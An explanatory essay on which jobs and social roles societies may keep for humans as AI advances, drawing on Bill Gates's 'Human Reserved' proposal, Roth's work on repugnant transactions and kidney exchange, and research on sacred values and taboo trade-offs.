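# Which Social Roles Societies Will Reserve for Humans as AI Grows Capable

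## What it means to reserve a role for humans

Some work may stay with people even after machines can do it just as well, because the law requires a person, people customarily expect one, or buyers want one. A human-only norm is a law, custom or shared expectation that a person fill a role even where a machine could, and a reserved role is one that such a norm protects. Societies have long had such norms without needing to notice them, since no machine could have sat on a jury or brought up a child. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on more human work, keeping people in a role becomes a decision that has drawbacks.

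### Gates's "Human Reserved" proposal

On 26 August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed that societies decide deliberately which activities to reserve for humans. In *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, the Italian version of an essay from his website, Gates (2026) calls activities "Human Reserved" if people would keep them for themselves even after AI and robots could take them over. He likes the phrase because it reminds him of nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to because they would lose too much. Gates does not say so, but the comparison also fits because a human-only norm starts to matter only when a capable machine is available, just as land needs protection only once someone can build on it.

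Bill Gates gives two grounds for reserving work for humans. One is economic: a machine may displace large numbers of people who cannot easily change jobs, such as a 55-year-old who has spent his whole career in construction. The other is the nature of the work itself. His first example is the care of his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. Paid carers looked after his father day and night and knew when he was hungry even when he could not tell them. "No robot could or should have done it," Gates wrote, as quoted in English in ThePrint's *Bill Gates wants job reservation for humans in the AI era* (2026). A good enough robot would disprove the claim that no robot could do the work, but not the claim that no robot should. His other example, a robot that tells a patient the disease is incurable, separates these claims more clearly, because Gates grants that a robot could technically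 do this and still thinks it should not.

In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, Gates said a job could be reserved permanently, so that "forever this job is done by humans", or temporarily, for workers who cannot realistically start again, such as factory workers late in their careers. Society might also phase AI into an occupation over years or decades. He would not want a complete ban in education or health care, where the profession might stay protected while its members use AI to do more.

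The press has reported Gates's remarks on childcare and jury service, made in the same interview, in two ways. According to Axios, he gave them as examples of roles for which humans are clearly better suited. Canadian HR Reporter's *'Human reserved'* (2026) presents them as jobs that a society keeps human on principle, whatever AI can do. The difference matters because if childcare is reserved only because people are better at it, the case for reserving it weakens as AI improves.

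Gates has also tried to estimate how many jobs such a scheme could save. "In a very extreme form of it", he told Axios, he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs at the start, and he could get no higher. GeekWire adds that he talked the problem through with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the ways to reach 40% included shorter workdays and earlier retirement. Some of the 40% therefore seems to come from dividing the same work among more people. The figure is best read as the upper limit of a thought experiment, not a forecast of how many roles people will insist on keeping.

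Axios listed the practical difficulties: which jobs qualify, who decides, how to stop companies from cheating, and how a country protects its jobs when foreign competitors automate theirs. Gates raises much the same questions in the essay but doesn't answer them. He expects the boundary to differ from place to place. Some countries may insist on human carers for old people, while Japan may welcome robots because its workforce is shrinking and it has too few young people to provide the care.

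Alongside reserved jobs, Gates proposes a tax on robots and on AI tokens (the units of text by which AI companies measure use). Employers could still buy a taxed machine if they thought it was worth the money, whereas reserving a job for humans is meant to keep machines out of it at any price. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* nonetheless treats the tax as the mechanism of the whole scheme.

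### Roles, tasks and ways of reserving

A role consists of several tasks, and most disputes about whether AI will "take" a role are about only some of them. In *‘Humans Only’*, an October 2026 article on what Gates's idea would mean for India, Sunny distinguishes between producing a first draft, checking it, understanding the client's circumstances and accepting responsibility for the decision. A machine can take over the first of these tasks, and the occupation will change but not disappear. In Gates's hospital example, finding the disease and telling the patient are likewise separate tasks, and his objection applies only to the second.

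Economists often draw the same distinction between automation, in which AI does the work in place of a person, and augmentation, in which it helps a person who still does the work. A radiologist who asks a program for a second opinion on a scan is using augmentation, while a hospital that sends out the program's reading without a radiologist has automated the task. Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with its models this way. In data from November 2025, 52% of conversations on its chat service were augmentation and 45% automation, and PPC Land gives the augmented share for February 2026 as 53%. Anthropic found that automation was still dominant in the November data for traffic that reached the model through other companies' software. Because these figures count conversations, they are weak evidence of who holds which job. For example, a translator who has the model translate one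 paragraph adds to the automated share but still has the job.

A role can therefore be reserved for humans even when AI does much of the work. A school may require a human teacher but let software set and mark every exercise. If AI takes over enough of the work, the role becomes nominal, meaning that a person holds the title while a machine in effect makes the decisions. For this reason, some researchers doubt that reserved roles could prevent gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions stop needing human participation.

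Human-only norms also differ in who does the insisting, and hence in how they might end.

| Form of reservation | Who insists on a person | Example | What would open the role to machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature or regulator | Jury service, for which the law summons citizens | A change in the law |
| Licence | A licensing body with legal backing | Flying an airliner, which takes a licensed pilot | A licence for machines, or a licence-holder who merely approves what the machine does |
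| Custom | Anyone who would think less of a person who broke it | A funeral eulogy from somebody who knew the dead | Enough people who no longer mind |
| Buyers' choice | Each customer | A hand-tailored suit | A change of taste, or a price gap too wide to ignore |

China has recently used the first form. Its rules on AI companion apps, as Gates describes them, forbid virtual relatives and virtual romantic partners for minors, which reserves those roles in a child's life for people. A licence usually works less directly. Lawmakers may have required a qualified person for a task without thinking about machines, and so excluded software by accident. Such a rule can keep a human in the job long after anyone has a reason for it, because nobody has rewritten it. When custom or buyers' choice reserves a role, there is no rule to repeal, and a change can go a long way before anyone comments on it.

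How a firm can cheat also depends on what protects the role. If a statute reserves the role for humans, a firm that uses AI instead breaks the law. If the role requires a licence, the firm may be able to comply on paper by having a qualified person sign whatever the system produces. If only buyers' preference protects the role, the firm can easily commit fraud by selling machine work as human work, so the protection is no stronger than buyers' ability to tell the two apart.

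### The person as means and the person as part of the role

In some roles, the human is a means to a result. Passengers want a driver in order to get somewhere, so a machine that drives as safely and cheaply gives them everything they wanted from the trip. In other roles, such as parent or athlete, being human is part of the role itself. A machine might feed a child, teach it to read and get it to bed on time, and the child would have excellent care but still no parent. Similarly, a motorcycle is faster than a sprinter but can't replace one in the hundred metres, because the event consists of people running.

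One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether anything people wanted from the role would be missing if a machine delivered exactly the same result. For drivers, the answer is mostly no. For many of the contested roles, the answer is mixed. Jurors are a means to an accurate verdict, and a machine might some day reach more accurate ones, but a defendant may also care about being judged by fellow citizens, which greater accuracy would not provide. Gates's father needed someone to notice that he was hungry, which is a result, but perhaps he also needed the company of people, which a machine could not provide by being better at noticing.

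The same test separates a reserved role from the policy of keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises an AI system or approves its decisions. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) points out that this policy usually rests on the assumption that the person is there because the machine still makes mistakes. That is a performance objection, meaning opposition to AI in a role because it does the work badly. A performance objection should fade as the work improves, whereas an objection of principle stays however well the machine performs. Plenty of people hold both objections about the same job, and while the machines are still poor there is little need to sort out which one accounts for their opposition.

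### Limits of preference and limits of morality

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He finds three limits to automation. The first is comparative advantage, the principle used to explain trade between countries, and it has nothing to do with human-only norms. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up 10 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. As long as machine time is scarce, more gets done if the person cooks and the machine writes. Susskind adds that this shows only that some work would remain, and the wage for it might be too low to live on.

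His other two limits concern how the work is done, regardless of how good the result is. The first is a limit of preference, which applies when people want a human to do the work. They may find an object beautiful because a person made it by hand, or enjoy watching a person do what few others can. They may also want empathy. Susskind thinks machines already do well at understanding what another person feels, but he sees no progress at all towards machines actually feeling it. A dying patient who wants somebody to share the suffering wants someone who can feel it. How long this preference lasts will depend partly on what people come to believe about the inner lives of machines.

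A moral limit applies when people think a human ought to do a task, whether or not anyone would enjoy it more that way. The standard examples are sentencing a criminal and deciding to fire a weapon. People argue that only humans can make moral judgements, that only a human can answer for the outcome, or that there is a kind of solidarity in being judged by someone who shares the same nature.

Susskind doubts that either limit is entirely safe. Preferences change, and few people have a lexicographic preference for human work, meaning one that no improvement in the alternative could outweigh. Someone who prefers a human doctor may still choose a machine that offers a better chance of survival. People might even come to prefer the machine's version. The moral limit depends on the argument for why humans ought to do the work. If that argument gives any weight to outcomes, a good enough outcome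 can override it. Only an argument that ignores outcomes is secure against progress, and Susskind expects that people who hold one will find it harder to live with as the machines get better.

He concedes that wanting something and thinking it right are often hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction still matters, because a moral judgment extends to other people's choices in a way that a preference does not. My taste for hand-brewed coffee gives me no reason to stop my neighbour from using a machine. But if I think it is wrong for a machine to sentence a prisoner, I will object to it in other people's trials, and I may object even if the prisoner asked for it.

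### Which roles are in question

Lists of jobs that will "survive AI" tend to mix these reasons together. One informal taxonomy, which assumes machines that outperform people in all mental and physical work, groups nannies, hospice carers and religious leaders with lobbyists and sommeliers. Its reasons include the price of robots, their trouble with eye contact, and the distrust people would feel just from knowing they were dealing with an AI. The first two are engineering problems. Only the distrust could remain after they were solved, and it does not obviously apply equally to nannies and sommeliers. The taxonomy also lists violin makers, partly because their market is too small to repay the development of a special robot, and plumbers, because their work is awkward and varied. It includes judges and legislators because people may refuse to hand over final decisions, but it mixes that refusal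 with worries about reliability. Every entry may be right as a forecast for some period, but a plumber who keeps his job because robots are expensive does not hold a reserved role. A role is reserved if the public would keep a human in it even when a flawless machine was available, as it might with a judge.

The question is which roles people will still fill when a machine can do the work at least as well, at no greater cost. This excludes jobs that people keep only because of comparative advantage, clumsy robots or unreliable software. It includes jobs covered by Gates's temporary protections, since these too would keep people in work that a machine could do. But those protections are an unusual case because they exist for the sake of current workers, and a generous pension might satisfy the same concern. They would probably lapse as those workers retire, unless another reason for wanting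 a human has emerged by then.

Until recently, this question could seem purely theoretical. In a New York Times interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), Gates said he was speaking now because recent progress had far surpassed his expectations. He considers Anthropic's coding tool better than he is, in a meaningful sense, at programming, the subject he knows best. He thinks robots will begin to compete for some physical tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. Canadian HR Reporter cites national statistics office figures showing that Canadian vacancies for people with less than three years' experience fell between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while vacancies for those with five years or more rose. This is consistent with AI taking junior work first, though vacancies can fall for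 other reasons. The Next Web reports that the head of the staffing company Adecco thinks AI is changing jobs without destroying them, and that some employers have quietly rehired people they had replaced.

Societies can decide which roles to reserve for humans before that dispute over the number of jobs is settled. A hospital that installs a diagnostic system must decide who will tell patients their diagnosis, even if it dismisses no doctors.

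## Repugnance: objecting to what others freely agree to

Economists have studied moral objections to other people's choices mainly in markets. Alvin Roth, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2012, used the term "repugnant transactions" in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) for trades that both sides want but other people dislike enough to restrict or prevent.

In an interview for The New Bazaar, *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), Roth adds the condition that any measurable harm to the objectors must be hard to identify. The interview began with the death of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who went to Switzerland at 90 to end his life with medical help. Kahneman wanted the service and a provider was willing to supply it, but many people who never met either of them think the law should forbid it. Roth's new book, *Moral Economics* (2026), covers cases from prostitution to organ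 sales. In his summary of it, *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy*, he remarks that opponents might not even know a transaction had happened unless somebody told them.

### Dislike, disgust and fear of harm

Repugnance differs from dislike because it includes the wish to stop other people from doing something. Many people would never eat horse meat, but in 1998 Californians voted, by 60% to 40%, to stop restaurants from serving it to anybody. The law was not about food safety or cruelty. As Roth read it, Californians could still kill a horse and sell the meat as pet food, as long as they did not expect a person to eat it.

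Disgust is a physical reaction, and people can feel it without repugnance, or repugnance without it. Most of us would find a kidney operation hard to watch, yet hardly anyone wants to ban it. Charging interest on a loan makes nobody feel sick, but many societies once thought it wicked. The sale of a kidney is a useful test case because the surgery is the same as for a gift, so disgust at the surgery can't explain why someone objects only to the sale. Disgust may still come first. A participant in a Chicago discussion of transplant ethics told Roth that almost everyone recoils for the first ten seconds from the idea of a market in organs. After more thought, some accept the market and others stay opposed for deeper reasons.

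People who fear harm usually ask for precautions. In dwarf tossing, a large person pays to throw a small one. Legislators worried about injuries could have required helmets and kneepads, but several French municipalities banned the activity. A dwarf who made his living from it challenged the bans, arguing that dignity consists in having a job. France's Council of State upheld them in 1995 because it found that the activity affronted human dignity, and a United Nations committee later sided with France. To tell repugnance from fear of harm, one can ask whether people would still object if the activity were perfectly safe. Objections often combine the two. Roth accepts, for example, that opponents of assisted dying may fear for vulnerable patients or for the trust between patients and doctors.

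Even with these distinctions, Roth found repugnance hard to predict. Wife carrying, in which men race over an obstacle course carrying women, has a world championship in Finland and no comparable movement to ban it. A supplier who pays a kickback to a company's purchasing agent commits a crime, while airlines openly reward business travellers for flights their employers pay for. Human-only norms are hard to predict for the same reason, since the public may refuse a machine in one role and still accept one in a role that looks much the same.

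### What money changes

Many acts that people admire as gifts become repugnant when somebody pays for them. Most people approve of lending to a friend, placing a child for adoption or donating a kidney, but charging interest, paying the birth mother and buying the kidney have all met with repugnance. Roth traces this to three worries, which he illustrates with organ sales.

One worry is objectification, the fear that a price turns something into a mere object. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation but said that trading in organs violated human dignity. Another worry is that a large payment might coerce poor people. When a group of transplant specialists proposed benefits for kidney donors that included $5,000 for pain and suffering, a critic replied that the sum might not sway a chief executive but could be several months' pay for a minimum-wage worker. The last worry is a slippery slope.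 If people could sell their kidneys, lenders might accept them as collateral, or a welfare office might count a spare kidney as an asset.

The argument from coercion is too broad if it condemns every payment that gets people to do what they otherwise would not, since most jobs depend on such payments. But it helps explain who objects to what. Roth told The New Bazaar that there would be much less repugnance of this sort if incomes were equal. Hild and Schmidhäuser similarly suggest that markets designed to reduce inequality between the parties may meet less resistance.

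### Kidney exchange

Roth helped design a way to get patients more kidneys without paying for them. About 130,000 Americans develop kidney failure each year, but surgeons perform fewer than 30,000 transplants. A healthy person needs only one kidney, so a relative can often offer the other. But the donor's blood type may be incompatible, or the patient may have antibodies that would attack the organ. A mother, for instance, can develop antibodies in childbirth to proteins her children inherited from their father, which may rule out a kidney from him or them.

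Suppose Ann wants to give a kidney to her husband Bob, and Carl wants to give one to his sister Dina, but neither donor matches. If Ann matches Dina and Carl matches Bob, each donor can give to the other's patient. American law forbids giving "valuable consideration" for an organ, so the pairs cannot sign a contract in which Ann gives today and Carl promises to give tomorrow. If Ann went first and Carl changed his mind, Bob would be left without a kidney. Surgeons therefore do all four operations at essentially the same time.

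A donor with no particular patient in mind makes longer chains possible. This donor gives to the patient in one pair, that patient's partner gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. Each pair receives a kidney before giving one, so if somebody backs out, the chain stops but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one.

In 2006 a transplant journal published the proposal for modest payments and, in the same issue, a report on kidney exchange by Roth and his colleagues. An editorial condemned the payment proposal, but the report drew no objection. The following year the House of Representatives voted 422 to 0 to exempt kidney exchange from the ban on valuable consideration. Exchange now accounts for about 30% of American transplants from living kidney donors, according to Thought Economics. Donors in an exchange also get something of enormous value in return, so most people evidently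 did not object to giving a kidney in return for something other than money.

Repugnance came back when American programmes began to include couples from poorer countries. In one case a Filipino man received a kidney from an American, and his wife gave one of hers to another American. When Roth pointed out that the man would otherwise have died, the World Health Organization's head of transplantation replied, "He should be dead," according to a passage from Roth's book that The New Bazaar's host read out. The official thought the patient's care was a matter for the Philippine medical system. The head of Spain's transplant organisation called Roth an organ trafficker. No donor had received money, so the inequality between the countries seems to have been enough to provoke these objections.

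### How firm the objection is

Fewer people oppose paying for organs when they are told what payment could achieve. In *Sacred Values?* (2015), the economists Julio Elias, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis reported an experiment with 3,417 US residents. Support for payment was 52% among people who received no information about its possible benefits and 72% among those who did.

That result left open how many people would refuse at any level of benefit. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, studied this question with 2,666 American adults. They randomly assigned each person one of eight payment systems, which differed in whether the donor received $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form such as tax credits, and from a public agency or the patient. Participants chose between their assigned system and the current ban five times, as the hypothetical number of transplants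 under the payment system rose from the current level to enough for everyone who needed one.

On average, 57% supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70% did if it met the entire need. About 46% supported payment however many extra transplants it produced, and 21% always opposed it. Another 18% opposed payment at first but supported it once the gain was big enough, almost 40% of them at the first increase they were offered. The rest moved the other way or showed no clear pattern.

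The size and form of the payment made little difference to support, but support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid, mainly because participants thought this unfair to other patients. The share who rejected payment at every level of benefit varied from 10% under one of the public systems to 30% under one in which patients paid. Some people who would reject payment under one set of rules, whatever the benefit, would therefore probably accept it under another. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, an earlier experiment by the same economists, found a similar difference. The median respondent would accept public payments if they raised the kidney supply by six percentage points, but private ones only if they raised it by thirty.

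Because these answers concerned imaginary policies, Elias and colleagues also tested whether people would give up money for their view. They offered each participant an extra dollar for letting the researchers donate a dollar to a foundation that favours wider compensation for donors. Of the people who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4% accepted, compared with 42.9% of the others. The gap suggests that the opponents meant what they said, though a dollar is a small sacrifice and most of the other participants turned the offer down too.

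### Popular repugnance and legal bans

Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, tested whether countries ban what most of their citizens find repugnant. They surveyed about 500 or more people each in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States. The survey described three transactions between people in a rich country and Maria, a married mother in the Philippines. In one she exchanged a kidney so that her husband could have a transplant, in another she was a paid surrogate mother, and in the third she was a prostitute.

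At least three-quarters of respondents in every country thought the kidney exchange should be legal, although German law effectively forbids kidney exchange and Spain bars people from poor countries from taking part. Majorities in every country would also allow surrogacy, which Germany and Spain ban. They supported it even though the couple in the story hired Maria because pregnancy would interrupt the wife's modelling career. Prostitution, which both Germany and Spain permit, had clear majority support only in Germany.

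Laws might still reflect a minority that feels strongly. Roth and Wang found no sign of this for surrogacy or kidney exchange, where opponents were no more likely than supporters to hold their view strongly. People were, however, more likely to support a transaction if their country allowed it. To explain the bans, Roth and Wang suggest looking at organised groups with professional or religious interests, which can shape a law when the wider public pays little attention. They also caution that survey answers may not predict the result of a referendum, in which campaigners would frame the question. A law that reserves a role for humans is therefore weak evidence that the public wants machines kept out of it.

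A ban without public support is also hard to enforce. Roth observes that American law punishes drug dealers and contract killers about equally harshly, yet drugs are easy to buy and hired killers are very hard to find. He attributes part of the difference to bystanders, who will report someone looking for a killer but not someone looking for heroin. Stanford (2026), in an article on the book, emphasises that drug users want the product, while nobody wants to be murdered. Both explanations suggest that clients would evade a ban on AI therapists, because they want the service and can use it at home on a phone, with no bystander to object.

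### Whether the concept fits AI

Roth's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) presents a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of attitudes to AI in 940 occupations. Such surveys use "repugnance" more strictly than Roth does, for the judgement that a use of AI is wrong whatever its benefits. In the kidney experiment, only the 21% who refused at every level would meet that standard. The 18% who changed sides could count as feeling repugnance in Roth's sense until the gain was large enough to outweigh it.

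Roth's definition works well where AI serves one consenting person. A patient may be happy to hear a diagnosis from an AI system and a company may be happy to provide it, while outsiders want the law to require a doctor. The definition works less well for judges and legislators. Their decisions bind people who never agreed to them, so a citizen who objects to a machine in those roles is an affected party and has a say.

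Workers are affected too. A doctor whose patients leave for an AI system suffers a measurable loss, and if she opposes the system to protect her income, she is acting out of self-interest. Patients who still want a human doctor also have a stake, because human doctors may become scarce and expensive if most people switch to AI.

In public debate, self-interest and repugnance are easy to confuse, because people with money at stake have good reason to make moral arguments. Roth suspects that life insurers did this when they campaigned against letting dying people sell their policies to investors. The insurers may still have been sincere, since in laboratory bargaining experiments people's views of what is fair tend to match what would benefit them.

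One way to separate the two is to compare people whose jobs are at risk with people whose jobs are not. The Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?*, an analysis of a Pew survey, found that nearly three in four American workers worried about AI's effect on workers in general, but only one in three about its effect on themselves. Most of this concern is therefore not narrowly selfish. It need not be repugnance either, because people who worry about other workers' jobs are worrying about harm to them, and should stop worrying if those workers lose nothing.

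A more direct test would be to guarantee doctors their present income for life. If they then drop their opposition, they were defending their income. Researchers could also test how doctors react to a human competitor, such as a cheaper doctor abroad who sees patients by video. A doctor who objects just as strongly to the foreign colleague is probably protecting her livelihood, whereas one who objects only to the machine has some further reason. The clearest case would be a remote village that has never had a doctor and could not attract one, because an AI system there would take nobody's job. Outsiders who still wanted to forbid the system despite good evidence that it was safe would be showing repugnance in Roth's sense.

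## Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Roth collected many repugnant transactions but found no rule to predict them. Psychologists have looked for one by studying the comparisons that offend people, especially comparisons with money. Their findings are also relevant to replacing people with machines, since the usual reason for doing so is that machines are cheaper.

Suppose a town spends $600,000 a year on a nursery where human carers look after 40 small children. A company offers an AI system, with robots for the lifting and feeding, that would do the work equally well for $300,000. The council could dismiss the carers and either keep the $300,000 it saves or spend it on a second AI nursery for 40 children who would otherwise have no care. The carers lose their jobs either way, but the theory predicts that people would be outraged if the council kept the money and would feel something closer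 to regret if it opened the second nursery.

### Four models of relationships

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argue that people run their relationships on four models, and that each model allows only certain comparisons.

| Model | How people deal with each other | Comparison that makes sense | In the nursery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | They give what they can and take what they need, without keeping accounts | Who belongs to the group | A carer comforts whichever child is crying |
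| Authority ranking | Superiors direct and inferiors defer | Who ranks above whom | The head tells the trainees what to do |
| Equality matching | They take turns and return favours | How many turns somebody owes | Parents take turns to run a Saturday session |
| Market pricing | They exchange things at a rate | Ratios, such as prices and wages | The town pays carers by the hour |

Any of the four models can govern the same thing. Someone who asks his mother for the bill after a holiday dinner insults her, while a restaurant owner expects payment. Cultures also differ over which model governs what. In much of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours will happily help cultivate a field in return for beer and help later. They would be insulted by an offer of wages, although the same people work for wages elsewhere.

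A trade-off becomes taboo when someone values a thing by one model and other people think a different model governs it. The comparison offends them because of what it seems to reveal about the person making it. A father who named the price he would take for his daughter, for example, would show that he was a bad father. Difficulty alone does not make a comparison offensive, since people can struggle to choose between two job offers without offending anyone.

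Fiske and Tetlock expect outrage to grow with the distance between the models, in the order the table lists them. Pricing something communal, such as a kidney, is a three-step move and should cause the most outrage. In the American Civil War, a rich conscript could pay another man to serve in his place, which put a price on a duty that was supposed to fall equally on everyone. This is a one-step move, and people today tend to think it wrong but not inhuman. Moves in the other direction cause less offence, and a shopkeeper who gives food to a hungry family may even win praise. Most of this was still hypothesis in 1997, with some support from pilot studies, and the order of the models seems to differ in some cultures.

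Childcare already involves money, but people are good at keeping market pricing separate from other models within a single event. At an embassy dinner, the host has bought the food and paid the cooks, while the guests eat as much as they like and nobody counts. In the nursery, likewise, the town pays wages and the carers comfort the children, and nobody has to compare the two until a council proposes to save $300,000 and must compare them in public. The Moose people of Burkina Faso expressed the same horror in a myth about their French colonisers. They believed that French parents kept accounts and gave each grown child an itemised bill for its upbringing.

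The theory does not determine which model people will apply to something new. Fiske and Tetlock expect people to argue by analogy, so supporters might compare the AI nursery to a baby monitor and opponents might compare it to an understaffed orphanage. If outrage at the price is the only evidence that people see childcare as communal, the explanation is circular and predicts nothing. A researcher would have to establish how people see childcare beforehand, perhaps by asking them whether a carer who counted her hugs would be doing the job badly.

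The theory also does more to explain why people object to cutting the cost of care than why they object to a machine providing it. If the AI system cost the same as the carers, nobody would be trading care for money. Any remaining objection would need another explanation, such as a belief that a machine cannot belong to the group that shares the care.

### Protected values

Other psychologists encountered the same refusals while studying decisions. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Tetlock's term is "sacred values". In the definition that Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote, a moral community treats such a value as having infinite significance, which rules out any comparison with ordinary goods. The two terms mean much the same thing, though only Tetlock's definition refers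 to a community.

In economic terms, a protected value has an infinite rate of exchange, because no sum of money makes up for losing any amount of it. This is a problem for cost-benefit analysis. If one resident puts an infinite value on human carers, the town's average is infinite, whatever everybody else thinks. If another resident puts an infinite value on a childcare place for every child, the council cannot reach any decision by adding up values.

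Baron and Spranca propose that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, and that people therefore care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. Several features follow from this, and Lim and Baron found them among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. People with a protected value tend to think a small violation is as bad as a large one. They also tend to think it is wrong to invest in a company that commits the violation, deny that any trade-off is necessary, and get angry when others make trade-offs. A parent who holds human childcare as a protected value would therefore be likely to object as much to one AI nursery as to ten, and to refuse to own shares in the company that supplies them, even if her refusal made no difference to any child.

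### The hospital administrator

In the best-known experiment on taboo trade-offs, from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. This is a taboo trade-off because it weighs a life against money. In the other version, he had one liver for two dying boys, a tragic trade-off between lives. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

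In the taboo version, observers approved most of an administrator who saved Johnny at once, and they thought less of one who saved him only after much deliberation. In the tragic version, they thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, whichever boy he saved, because it showed that he took the choice seriously.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that people who encounter a taboo trade-off try to reaffirm their own values, a response the researchers call moral cleansing. After reading about an administrator who put a price on the boy's life, participants were more willing to support organ donation. Merely thinking about the trade-off seems to have been enough to prompt this response, since the participants had done nothing wrong themselves.

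If the council presents the AI nursery as a way to save money, a councillor who commissions a six-month study of the costs will probably lose public trust, even if she later votes to keep the carers. A rival who rejects the idea on the first day will probably gain trust. Some parents may respond by volunteering at the nursery. If the issue is instead how to provide places for children who have none, the same study will probably make the councillor look conscientious.

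### Offers that make opposition worse

People who want to overcome resistance usually offer something in return. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students responded to such offers. All three groups opposed the proposed compromises, but only some members were absolutists, who ruled out compromise however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land.

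The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three hypothetical peace deals to react to. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank. A second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third version offered no money, but the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. The symbolic concession made absolutists less angry in all three groups. It also reduced support for violence among the refugees and, on weaker evidence, among the settlers. It did not seem to make anyone more confident that the deal would succeed, so absolutists probably did not soften because they thought the deal had become more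 useful.

Raising an offer can also make it less acceptable. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes interviews with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers about how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Interviewees found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. Families would accept a modest sum for the loss of a wage earner or a demolished house, but a large sum would make it look as if the bomber had acted for money.

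In the nursery, the equivalent of the American billion would be a rebate for every family that accepts the AI system. The rebate would probably persuade parents who only mildly prefer human carers. It would probably make parents who hold human care sacred even angrier, because the council would now be trying to buy their consent as well, and a larger rebate would probably offend them more.

### Strong opinions, weakly held

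Other studies suggest that many values that people call absolute are less firm than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest or buying clothes made with child labour. In 57% of their answers, the students ruled the action out however great the benefit. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that might justify the actions they had ruled out. They could do so for about half of these actions, but withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute answers. The effect was larger in a later experiment, where the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the questions for which participants had tried to think of counterexamples and hardly changed on the others.

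People were also less absolute when the risk of harm was small. In another experiment, participants played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, wipe out a wild plant. Even participants who had ruled out any such harm approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in under 8%. If they had placed infinite value on avoiding the harm, they should have refused at any odds, since even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", although these participants still refused in more than half of cases even at the most favourable odds.

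The Middle East also provides contrary evidence. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible peace deals to the status quo. The deals they liked best brought tangible improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement.

These results can be reconciled. A representative sample includes many people who are not absolutists, and a deal can be popular on average even if a minority finds it unbearable. Baron and Leshner's participants were mostly students answering questions about dolphins and rainforests, in which few had much personal stake, while the settlers were asked about land where they had built their homes. The methods also differed, since asking people to think of their own exceptions doesn't involve trying to buy anything from them. The kidney survey showed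 that the same question can also draw both absolutist and non-absolutist answers from different people.

A town should therefore expect fewer true absolutists about childcare than its first public meeting suggests. It cannot identify them by how strongly they speak, because people with less firm convictions use the same absolute language.

### Turning a taboo choice into a tragic one

The administrator's $1 million would have paid for equipment and doctors that would presumably have saved other patients. The taboo version therefore also had lives at stake on both sides, but nobody had mentioned the other patients. To redescribe a taboo trade-off as a tragic one, a speaker says what the money would buy, identifies the people who would benefit, and presents their claim as the same kind as that of the people who would lose. The council, for example, would discuss 40 children on a waiting list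 instead of $300,000.

This should work because a choice within a single model makes sense to people even when it is painful. They can compare one child's need for care with another's in a way that they can't compare it with a road repair. Baron and Leshner found some support for this. When people with protected values thought of an exception, it was more often a trade in kind, such as lives for lives, than a trade for something different, although earlier survey questions may have suggested such trades to them. In about two-thirds of cases where two protected values conflicted, participants did not think it immoral to sacrifice one of them.

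The evidence for redescription is still indirect. Tetlock and colleagues compared two different choices, a life against money and a life against a life, rather than two descriptions of the same choice. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, did describe outcomes in either positive or negative terms. The wording had robust effects on people with few protected values and none on people with strong ones. Redescription may succeed where rewording fails because it gives people new facts about who benefits, but this result suggests that the firmest opponents will be hard to persuade.

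Some of the peace deals added the benefit of a life free from war. Many people would call that sacred, but it still hardened the absolutists' opposition. Apparently, such a benefit can only soften opposition if the listeners themselves consider it as sacred as their own claim.

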